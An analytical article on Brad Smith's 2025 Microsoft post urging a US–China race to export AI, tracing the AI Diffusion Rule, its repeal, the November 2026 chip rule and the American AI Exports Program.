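# Brad Smith's "The Golden Opportunity for American AI" and Microsoft's case for a US–China race to spread AI

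## What the post argued and how it was received

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, trained as a lawyer, joined the company in the early 1990s and represents it in many of its dealings with governments. On 3 January 2025 he published a long Microsoft blog post, *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), setting out what he wanted from the new Congress and the incoming Trump administration. GeekWire pointed out that it was the new Congress's first day, and Donald Trump's second term was about two weeks away.

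Smith started from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that raises productivity across most of an economy instead of doing a single job, as a lawnmower does. Electricity is another example, since it changed factories, offices and homes, and Smith called AI the electricity of our age. On this view, a country gains from AI mainly by using it widely, and economists call that spread diffusion. The word can mean the spread of AI through a country's own economy or the spread of that country's AI to buyers abroad. Smith wanted both, but his case for diffusion at home is much stronger than his case for diffusion abroad.

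### What Smith asked of Washington

The first of Smith's three priorities was infrastructure and research. He expected private companies to pay for the datacenters where AI models are trained and run, and he wanted the government to fund research. He argued that American innovation since the Second World War has rested on publicly funded basic research and on companies that turn the results into products. He asked Trump and Congress to give more to the National Science Foundation and the universities, and to build on a 2019 executive order in which Trump had promoted federal investment in AI research and wider access to federal data and computing. He asked for nothing on electricity supply or building permits, but both were prominent four months later in *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. In it, Smith (2025) asked for faster federal permits and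 a modernised grid, and estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over a decade.

Smith's second priority was skills. He wanted a national AI talent strategy to make AI training useful and accessible to every American. Most people would need only enough fluency to use AI as they now use a laptop, while others would train as engineers or learn to fit AI into a business. As precedents, he cited the apprenticeships and technical associations that spread ironworking in Britain, the land-grant colleges that supplied American industry with mechanical engineers, and the new computer science departments that produced the programmers of the late twentieth century. He conceded that AI will displace some jobs but said Microsoft's own training work had made him confident that the gains would be larger, which is thin evidence for so large a claim. He did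 not specify an amount of public money or name a bill.

The post turned last to exports. The United States already used export controls to keep advanced AI chips from China. These are government rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence to do so. Smith accepted the controls, but he wanted them to protect chips inside secure datacenters while leaving American companies free to expand quickly and supply allies reliably. He also warned against "heavy-handed regulations" at home. Later that month the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to much of the world, and his general plea now applied to a specific rule.

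### The case for exporting fast

Smith's argument about foreign markets runs in five steps:

1. Technology markets can have network effects, where a product gains value for each user as more people use it. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and the fastest first mover will probably win.
2. Telecoms equipment is the precedent. Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early products and defined the international standards. Then the Chinese company Huawei invested in innovation, China's government subsidised its sales, and its equipment became the backbone of many countries' networks, especially in the developing world. By 2020 the first Trump administration was treating Huawei's 5G equipment as a security problem.
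3. China is starting to do the same with AI. It offers developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promises to build them datacenters, and a country that standardises on a Chinese platform will probably stay with it.
4. The United States has better technology, more trusted products, and private capital on a scale that China will find hard to match.
5. Washington therefore has little need to match Chinese subsidies. It should clear the way for American companies.

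The Huawei story fits the first step badly. By Smith's own account, Western firms moved first and lost ground to a latecomer with subsidised equipment. If telecoms is a guide, being first gives a supplier little protection and price matters a lot. A defender could answer that Huawei was first in the countries that mattered, those that had not yet built much of a network. Smith leaned towards this view in a July 2025 interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank on whose board he sits, when he said that American companies have to get to the rest of the world first (CSIS, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith*, 2025). But in the same answer he attributed China's success in African telecoms to subsidy.

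Smith also treated network effects and switching costs as the same thing. A messaging app has a network effect because each new member gives the others someone else to write to. When a country stays with its telecoms supplier, it is usually because replacing the equipment is expensive. Economists call this a switching cost, and it can keep a customer even if nobody else buys the product. Smith gave no measure of either for AI. He did hedge, calling the network effects "potential" and writing that the first mover "likely" wins the race. He cited "early signs" that China was offering chips and datacenters but named no country that had received an offer.

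*Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, an essay in AI Frontiers, objects that a larger market share in one layer of AI technology does not automatically bring share in the others, and that sometimes the opposite happens. Smith himself, in his Senate testimony, listed the Chinese lab DeepSeek alongside Anthropic, Google and Mistral when he described the layer of AI models that sits on top of the datacenters. A ministry in Nairobi could rent American servers and run a Chinese model on them, and it isn't obvious which country would have won that customer.

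The claim that Washington can leave subsidies to Beijing depends on private money reaching the same places. Smith offered Microsoft's own plans as evidence that it would. The company planned to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years. It was working with G42, an AI company backed by the United Arab Emirates, to build in Kenya, and with the investment firms BlackRock and MGX on a fund that might reach $100 billion. Smith wrote that Microsoft represented the American effort "more than any other single entity", which also means he has an interest in the policy. He briefly acknowledged that development banks and foreign aid might have a role in parts of the developing world. By July he had gone further, telling CSIS that 43 per cent of Africa's population still has no electricity and that American development finance and the World Bank would probably have to help. This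 matters because commercial investors go where customers can pay, and Smith expected China to subsidise most heavily in places where many cannot.

### The debt to Jeffrey Ding

Much of Smith's history closely tracks a book he did not mention, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding asks why some countries overtake others during industrial revolutions. He argues that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its own economy, and that this depends more on a broad base of ordinary engineers than on a handful of brilliant ones. He rejects the usual explanation, which he calls the leading-sector model, that the winner dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or consumer electronics in the twentieth.

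His American example is machine tools, which cut metal and wood precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers to spread the method, while Germany trained enough but taught them mostly theory. American colleges, many of them land-grant institutions, kept their teaching close to workshop practice, and interchangeable parts spread from one industry to the next. Smith's post follows the same sequence of ironworking, machine tools and computing, and also points to colleges and apprenticeships as the explanation.

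The post does not name Ding. Smith credited him about six weeks later, when he interviewed Ding on his own podcast in an episode dated 12 February 2025, Tools and Weapons' *Jeffrey Ding* (2025). Smith called Ding's book the most important one about technology published in 2024 and told him that Microsoft had bought 600 copies, starting with one for Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Smith may not have got the general idea from Ding alone. In an interview with the World Economic Forum that seems to date from 2024, he had already argued that the Dutch gained more than the Germans from a technology the Dutch had not invented, because they used it more.

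Ding's theory strongly supports Smith's second priority but gives almost no support to the third. It predicts that Kenya will grow faster if Kenyan firms adopt American AI, but it doesn't address what the United States gains from the sale. Ding came close to saying this on the podcast. While discussing China's wish to build all its own technology, he remarked that a country intent on adoption "shouldn't be that concerned about who is supplying the technology". Smith had just made a similar point, that a country need not produce its own chips as long as it has a secure source of supply.

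In the 1980s Japan did so well in consumer electronics that many American scholars and commentators expected it to become the leading technological power. It never did, and Ding argues that this was because the United States spread computing more widely through its own economy than Japan did.

So the export argument needs its own explanation of how exports benefit the United States, and there are several. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, gives a commercial one, in which American companies win market share abroad and put the revenue into research at home, which helps them stay ahead in the most advanced models. Carnegie also gives a political one, that a country whose technical standards are built into foreign systems gets a say when other governments write rules on privacy and security. Smith told CSIS that exports create American jobs, and not only in software, since the backup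 generators at Microsoft's Polish datacenters come from Indiana and Minnesota. The Huawei story also illustrates a security argument about who supplies the equipment that other countries depend on.

These are respectable reasons. But the commercial one, revenue that pays for the next frontier model, reflects the leading-sector thinking that Ding wrote his book against. The best way to reconcile it with Ding's argument is probably what Smith called a flywheel in his Senate testimony, in which customers adopt applications, the market grows, and the growth pays for more datacenters. If foreign customers help pay for infrastructure that Americans also use, exports could speed diffusion at home. Smith did not develop this point, and it does not depend on a race that one country wins.

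### What the $80 billion counts

Most readers came to the post through Smith's statement that Microsoft was "on track to invest approximately $80 billion" in AI-enabled datacenters in fiscal 2025, more than half of it in the United States. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so the year was half over when the post appeared. CFO Dive reported that capital spending had reached $20 billion in the first quarter, and that Amy Hood, the finance chief, had told investors in October to expect increases. Four quarters at that rate come to $80 billion, so anyone who had listened to Hood could already have estimated roughly the same total.

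The $20 billion was all of Microsoft's capital spending, so spending $80 billion in a year on "AI-enabled datacenters" leaves little for anything else. Smith's phrase must therefore cover nearly everything the company builds, including servers for ordinary cloud customers.

Microsoft gives two figures for what it went on to spend. Its cash-flow statement counts what it paid during the year for property and equipment. The larger figure, which executives use on earnings calls, adds finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

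| Fiscal year (to 30 June) | Cash paid for property and equipment | Capital spending including finance leases |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $44.5 billion | over $50 billion |
| 2025 | $64.6 billion | more than $80 billion (Smith, July 2025) |
| 2026 | $115.9 billion | more than $145 billion |

Smith's $80 billion should be compared with the right-hand column, not with the $64.6 billion, so Microsoft did not miss its target. The fiscal 2026 total in that column comes from Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*, which also reports that about two-thirds of the last quarter's spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Unlike the power stations in Smith's comparison, then, a datacenter contains much that will need replacing within years.

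Smith's headline figure looks modest by the standards of late 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $331.8 billion for fiscal 2026 and spent cash equal to about 35 per cent of revenue on property and equipment, up from 18 per cent two years earlier. In the three months to September 2026 it spent $45.2 billion, more than half of Smith's annual figure, though Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, noted that it had forecast over $50 billion. An accounting change now makes these totals harder to compare with earlier ones. Hood has lengthened the assumed life of datacenter buildings from 15 years to 25, which moves some future leases out of capital spending. According to Fortune (2026), the change lowers the expected figure for 2026, apparently the calendar year, from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing how much Microsoft invests.

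### Reception

Most press coverage focused on the $80 billion. The AFP news agency's report, which ran as Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is ‘the electricity of our age’* (2025), opened with the figure, and most technology sites put it in the headline. Fox Business' *Microsoft offers incoming Trump administration suggestions on AI policy* led instead with the advice to Trump and Congress. TipRanks reported that Microsoft's shares were up about 1 per cent that afternoon, which is too small a move to attribute to the post.

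Reporters disagreed about whether the $80 billion figure was remarkable. Wood (2025), in *Microsoft will splurge $80 billion on AI data centres in fiscal 2025*, called it eye-watering and significant even for Microsoft, and compared it with the year before. The technology site Thurrott found it unsurprising because Microsoft had been spending about $20 billion a quarter. Both reactions are fair, since the rise over fiscal 2024 was steep but investors had known about it for months.

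The same article, Thurrott's *Microsoft to Spend $80 Billion on AI Datacenters in FY 2025*, accused Microsoft of pandering to the incoming administration. Plenty in Smith's post supports the charge. Smith returned several times to Trump's 2019 executive order, called its focus on skills "prescient", and praised the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states from Trump's first term. But he also urged Trump to build on the best of the previous four years of AI diplomacy, including work in the G7, which suggests that flattery was not his only aim. He probably used the praise to help present requests that Microsoft would have made to any president.

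The post appeared as a link on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. After Smith repeated his warning about foreign markets to the Senate in May, a Chinese article discussed his testimony and drew the equivalent lesson for China, that it should export its technology, build an open-source ecosystem and set standards while the United States puts up barriers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit* includes a translation of the article.

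Few critics of the idea of an AI race addressed Smith's post by name, focusing instead on more strident advocates and claims. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* discusses at length a message to Trump titled "America Must Win the AI War" from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It also discusses the investor Marc Andreessen, who used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, disputes the claim that whoever first builds a superintelligence will dominate the world. Smith's post doesn't mention superintelligence, and the race he described is a contest for customers.

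Other objections do apply to Smith's argument. A column for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the race metaphor implies a finish line, a winner and a loser. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* agrees with Smith that adoption is what counts, but describes an endless contest between platforms in which several can prosper at once. That contradicts his claim that the fastest first mover will probably win.

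Ding's own position is close to the Asia Society's. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argued that the United States is training for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when it should prepare for a "diffusion marathon". He explained in a later interview, *China vs. USA* (2026), that he means the progress each country makes in spreading AI through its own economy, over decades and with no obvious finish line. Electricity, for example, raised American productivity only some forty years after the first dynamo. Ding is also less alarmed about China than Smith's post suggests. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China is far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity to spread technology at home.

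Smith has not answered these critics directly. The closest he has come is his Senate testimony, where he called the race "both a sprint and a marathon" and said that no company or country could win it alone. He had gone further on his podcast, describing a race that any country can enter by adopting AI quickly and broadly, which is hardly a race against China. He told CSIS that no technology has reached everyday use by 80 per cent of Americans in under a decade, and that AI will probably take up to twenty years. That estimate is sensible, and it leaves customers plenty of time to change suppliers. The first mover would still win only if choices made in the first few years locked buyers in for the rest of the period, and the only evidence Smith has offered for that is Huawei.

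## Microsoft and the rules on exporting AI chips

In his January 2025 post, Smith asked only for "pragmatic" export controls, a word that hardly anyone would oppose. Ten days later, on 13 January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Smith spent the next few months asking the Trump administration to remove the rule's quantitative caps and keep its qualitative standards, but the administration abandoned the whole rule. When it wrote a replacement in November 2026, it was mainly worried about Chinese companies getting access to American chips, and much less about foreign customers losing confidence in American suppliers.

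### How the rule worked

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced AI models could help hostile states and terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also predicted large benefits from the same models when vetted users work with them under secure conditions. So the rule aimed to keep the biggest clusters of chips in trusted places while letting ordinary commerce continue. It also put export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

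Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out the three tiers. Countries in the first tier, the United States and 18 allies including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. The third tier included Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The caps applied to the second tier, which covered every other country.

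Poland, for example, was a second-tier country. A Polish company could import about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, then standard for AI work, each year without a licence. Larger orders counted against a national quota of about 50,000 such chips for 2025 to 2027, which would double if Poland signed an agreement with Washington. A Polish cloud company that met American security requirements could go well past the quota by becoming a National Validated End User. TecEx's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* puts the limit for that status at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years.

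Microsoft would have had a different allowance. As a company based in a first-tier country, it could apply to be a Universal Validated End User. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), this status let a company place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one second-tier country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment add in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that no more than 25 per cent could go to the second tier as a whole, and that American companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.

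If Microsoft owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could put up to 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the national quota, and up to 250,000 in total across the second tier. It would reach that overall limit after placing the maximum in three countries and 40,000 in a fourth.

The caps and the standards therefore depended on each other. Datacenter operators had a strong reason to accept BIS's security conditions because doing so got them past the national quota. Without the quota, the government would have needed another way to make operators comply, and would probably have attached the conditions to every large sale. Smith may have had this in mind, but he didn't say so.

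The United Arab Emirates was also in the second tier, but American exporters had needed a licence to send it advanced chips since 2023. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe how Microsoft and G42 grew frustrated as they waited for officials to work through their deal. Repealing the Diffusion Rule would lift the restrictions on Poland but leave the Emirates under the older licence requirement.

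### Smith's objection

Smith responded on 27 February 2025 in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He praised the rule's requirements for secure, certified datacenters and its restrictions on adversaries' use of AI services, and he asked that the Commerce Department have enough resources to approve applications quickly and catch smugglers. He wanted the caps removed, along with second-tier status for countries friendly to the United States, of which he named nine: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

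Smith's Senate testimony of 8 May made the same request and listed the same nine countries. For the wider argument, he reused whole passages of the January post, including its account of Huawei and its claim that China was starting to offer subsidised chips. He mainly added that Microsoft was now building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, some of them in regions where China had concentrated its own investments.

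The argument against the caps is that customers in a capped country will begin to doubt that American companies can sell them the computing they will need in future, and will then look for another supplier. Smith assumed they would turn to China, which he thought "obvious".

The first link is plausible, though the caps were looser than Smith implied. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that most datacenters contain far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, so the quota would have covered much of the commercial demand in most countries, with India the main exception. Smith's example was a $700 million expansion in Poland, which he had just announced. If Microsoft spent all of it on chips at roughly $30,000 each, it would get about 23,000, less than half the Polish quota. Smith did not say that Microsoft expected to reach a limit in any country.

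Smith was talking about confidence, which customers can lose well before they run short of chips. A datacenter lasts much longer than three years, and nobody in Poland could know what the country's quota would be after 2027. India and Israel complained about being left out of the first tier. A government planning its digital economy would probably dislike depending on an allowance that the US government could change.

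The second link depends on China having chips to sell, and Smith offered very little evidence that it did. He gave no figure for Chinese production or exports, and he described the chips that China was offering as "scarce". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call foreign competition to American cloud companies, especially from China, "latent but real" and think it could surge if Washington restricted exports too tightly, but that is a forecast about later years. The smuggling of American chips into China suggests that China was short of good chips in 2025, since companies with plenty at home would have little reason to smuggle foreign ones. A Polish buyer who wanted 60,000 advanced chips that year probably could not have got them from China.

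Such a buyer could also have rented computing nearby, from an American company's datacenter in Germany, a first-tier country with no cap. Some customers need computing close by, because distance slows a service down or because the law requires data to stay in the country, but many do not. Smith's argument works in the short run only if customers would choose Chinese computing at home over American computing across the border. His case would have been stronger over ten years, with Chinese chips improving and the caps still in place.

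### What the caps were for

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe the rule more sympathetically, as a compromise between controlling powerful AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing.

Smuggling was the most immediate problem. The Biden administration had put controls on chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because chips were reaching China from there, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. When countries were added to the list one at a time, smugglers could move to those not yet on it, whereas a worldwide system left them fewer places to go. But the rule allowed each company 1,700 chips without a licence, so a smuggler could collect a large number by setting up several shell companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have cut the allowance to about 300.

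They also warned that without limits, companies would move computing offshore to places where governments offered subsidies, cheap labour and light regulation, including the Gulf states, which do not share all of America's interests. Smith's security standards don't address this, because guards and audits can stop someone from taking chips out of a datacenter but can't stop the host government from seizing the building. His closest answer was that the "solid majority" of Microsoft's computing power would stay in the United States. Microsoft could change that plan, which did not bind its competitors.

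Rationing chips also gives Washington bargaining power, because it can offer more of them in exchange for concessions. A government that can already buy as many chips as it likes has no reason to make such a trade. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested that the Gulf states might give up their investments in Chinese AI and semiconductors to get more chips.

They still thought that the Biden administration had made several mistakes, and they agreed with Smith on some of the fixes. They wanted to put Israel, Switzerland and all of the EU, including Poland, in the top tier, raise India's quota, and drop the 7 per cent limit, which they thought would do little for security. But they would have kept an overall limit on how much computing American cloud companies could place in second-tier countries. This was a better proposal than Smith's because it would have removed his most persuasive grievances,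 such as the treatment of Poland, while still partly addressing the offshoring problem.

### The withdrawal and Microsoft's part in it

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and from America's partners and allies, but does not single out any company.

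Microsoft was one of many critics of the rule. Oracle, another American cloud company, used the phrase "flood the zone" for a policy of exporting with few restrictions. Foreign governments were also complaining, and the new administration had little reason to defend a regulation that its predecessor had issued a week before leaving office. Microsoft's February post came early enough that it could have contributed to the decision, but the Senate testimony almost certainly came too late. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy published their article on the day of the testimony, and by then the administration had already signalled that it intended to repeal the rule.

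The security standards mostly did not survive, which suggests that Microsoft was not decisive, because those standards were what distinguished its request from a plain demand for repeal. BIS created a programme for approving secure foreign datacenters in the autumn of 2024, and the Diffusion Rule later expanded it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 January 2026 as the date when the baseline security obligations were to take effect, eight months after BIS gave up enforcement. An investment newsletter article, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports that the November 2026 rule removed the programme from the regulations, but elsewhere mentions only its caps, so some of the 2024 version may remain.

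After the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, because that requirement was older than the rule. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which BIS explained this.

The administration had meanwhile loosened its policy towards China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, subject to conditions. Smith had treated keeping advanced chips from adversaries as common ground, but within a year of the Diffusion Rule the administration was willing to consider allowing sales of some of them to China.

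### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It mainly targeted a gap in the old controls. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy a restricted chip could therefore rent time on one in a Malaysian datacenter, for example.

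Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a datacenter, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. By the conversion Perkins Coie used for the old quotas, this is only about 760 high-end chips. Morrison Foerster notes that datacenters networked to work as one are counted together, and that operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

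The rule also restores the pre-2025 licence requirements for countries such as the UAE and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, found that these five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

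| Buyer | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company | Share of a national quota, or more with approved security | No quota or general licence requirement |
| Microsoft in Poland | Up to 7 per cent of its AI computing, with approved security | No quota or general licence requirement |
| Malaysian company | Same as the Polish company | Licence needed |
| Microsoft in Malaysia | Same as in Poland | No licence, but the exporter must report |

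All four buyers also face the new control if they serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

The new control is much closer to standards than to caps. Washington no longer rations chips by country, and the threshold depends on who uses a datacenter. In February 2025 Smith asked the administration to keep both the restrictions on use and the security standards. The new control does roughly what he wanted the use restrictions to do, but it does not bring back the security certification he also praised. Of the nine countries he wanted out of the second tier, Singapore, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE now have licence requirements.

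Smith had not asked for special treatment for American companies in either the February post or the testimony, but Microsoft gains from it because it can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can. By Smith's own reasoning, this should worry Washington, because a Malaysian cloud company now has the same reason to doubt its future supply of chips as a Polish one had in 2025. That company's customers can turn to Microsoft, so they lose less than Smith's argument would suggest, but a government that wants locally owned datacenters has a new reason to talk to Chinese suppliers.

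There is little sign that Microsoft's campaign led to the rule. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. Johnson writes that American policymakers were scrutinising a business associate of Huang's at the Chinese company Megaspeed as a potential Chinese government asset. She reportedly helped broker $12 billion of chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the timing, but Wiley describes the rule as long awaited, and officials are unlikely to have drafted its 132 pages in a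 few days.

The five-country list also revives the problem the Diffusion Rule's designers tried to avoid. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in May 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS had to list Brazil at the same time as Malaysia and Thailand.

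## The federal programme to export American AI

The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages of American technology under the American AI Exports Program on 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its new chip rule. President Trump created the programme in July 2025 to get American AI adopted abroad before Chinese AI, which is also Smith's aim. Microsoft leads at least one of the packages. But there is no direct evidence that Smith inspired the programme, and it does little to assure foreign customers that American supply is reliable. In June 2026 the department gave them a new reason to doubt this when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

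### What the order created

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, on 23 July 2025. The order makes it American policy to support the use of American AI around the world and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. It required the Commerce Department to set up a programme within 90 days and to invite proposals from consortia (groups of companies that bid together).

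Each consortium had to offer a full-stack export package, a bundle covering five layers:

1. Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for preparing and labelling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and the systems around them.
5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

A foreign hospital group could in principle buy everything from one consortium, from the servers to the software its doctors use.

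The order promises selected packages priority access to federal loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, and feasibility studies. It set aside no new money for this support, which comes from existing agencies, chiefly the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation. The committee of officials that coordinates them dates from the Biden administration.

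### From the order to the 33 packages

In late October, Commerce requested comments in the Federal Register (2025) on 28 questions, including whether foreign companies should be able to join a consortium and whether it should select many consortia or few. It received 238 comments, and it is unclear whether Microsoft sent one. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), urged Commerce not to become a gatekeeper, since Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and others were already selling full-stack deployments abroad without its help. In Meridian's *Shaping the AI Frontier*, however, Microsoft's Gerry Petrella called for the programme to use the Export-Import Bank and the development finance agency to take AI to places that may not have it yet.

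The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It required an American company, the anchor member, to lead each consortium. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, could not take part even as subcontractors. American content was supposed to make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, though a bid that fell short could still succeed. A foreign company could be the main supplier of hardware or provide the models only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its own country. Bidders had to name a target market but didn't need to have a buyer.

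The call also covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A consortium could include a foreign model if an American-owned company deployed and supported it, unless the model was Chinese. These rules answer, in principle, the objection that selling American datacenters may do nothing for American models, but customers may buy only some of the layers, so they could still choose a Chinese model.

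Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce planned to check each one within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so it should have decided on even the complete applications submitted on the last day by about 20 September. The first 33 designations came eight weeks later.

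Microsoft is on Commerce's published list as an anchor member, IANS reports in *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, with several leading more than one. IANS also notes that selection brings government support but not an export contract.

Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, describes one example, a package from the software company Salesforce that combines its existing cloud system, its data-management business Informatica, its own and other companies' models, and its platform for AI agents. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The package may be easier to buy than the separate parts, but the government's endorsement is the main addition.

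American commercial diplomats will offer foreign buyers the packages from what Commerce calls a menu. Much of what is on offer is ordinary business software and cloud computing. By November the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence".

The endorsement brings introductions to foreign officials, faster handling of export licences and referrals for federal finance. The Commerce Department guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, and it may support companies outside the programme too. It set no limit on the number of winners and said it would designate any proposal it found to be in the national interest. With 33 packages on offer, priority can't be worth very much unless officials decide which ones to promote in each country.

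Commerce was due to open a second phase on 30 November for consortia that already have a specific foreign deal in view. These consortia need to supply only the layers their deal requires. This is closer to how companies normally sell technology and will probably be more useful than the menu.

### How closely it follows Smith

The order resembles Smith's January 2025 post most in its aim and least in its method. The table also draws on his Senate testimony in May, where he described AI as a "tech stack", and on his 9 July CSIS talk, which had the same title as the post.

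| Point | Smith | Executive Order 14320 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim abroad | Reach other countries before China does | Spread American AI worldwide and reduce dependence on adversaries' AI |
| The stack | Datacenters, models and applications | Those three, plus data systems and security |
| Who sells it | Companies and their chosen partners | Consortia that bid for government backing |
| Who pays | Mainly private investors, with development finance for poorer countries | Private investors, with priority access to federal finance |
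| Export controls | Keep the security standards and remove the caps | Comply with whatever rules are in force |

Smith's position on public money had changed before Trump signed the order. At CSIS in July, he compared Africa to American farms in the 1930s. Private companies had brought electricity to the cities, but much of the countryside went without until government and new kinds of finance helped provide it. The order's loans and guarantees are closer to that comparison than to the January post, which relied on private capital.

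The CSIS talk is also the best place to look for Smith's influence on the order, because it came two weeks earlier and dealt with packaging. Smith divided the competition with China into technology, packaging and trust. He thought American technology was at least as good as China's in every area. But he thought China might have "outplayed" the United States in packaging, and he wanted America to do better. The order made packages the centre of federal policy.

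The transcript weakens this as evidence. Smith credited the point about packaging to his interviewer, Navin Girishankar of CSIS, who had also referred to "the AI stack" as though it were a familiar term. Both ideas were evidently circulating in Washington. The order also gives jobs to several departments, so it was probably in draft by 9 July.

Other companies had made a similar case. In March, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan, reportedly including a plan to export "democratic AI". Their cover page allows the government to reuse the contents without attribution, so we can infer little from the fact that the order credits no company. Smith may have helped make the idea respectable, but the shared wording could have come from many people.

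Smith had also suggested modelling AI exports on civilian nuclear treaties, which the order did not do. Since the 1950s the United States has exported civilian nuclear technology under treaties known as 123 Agreements, which set conditions to stop buyers from making bombs or passing material to other countries. Smith told CSIS that more than 50 countries have them, and that Microsoft's arrangement with G42 in the UAE drew on the same idea. A similar treaty for AI could give buyers some assurance of supply in return for accepting security conditions. The American AI Exports Program offers faster consideration of a licence, which is much less useful to a government planning twenty years ahead.

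### Deals that would happen anyway

Federal support for an export is wasted if the company would have made the sale without it. Winter-Levy, who had co-written the Carnegie analysis of the AI Diffusion Rule, and Tawil made this their main criticism in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in Just Security before the first bids were due. They pointed out that the first project marketed under the programme was a datacenter in South Korea, a close ally with a strong technology industry that already bought from American companies.

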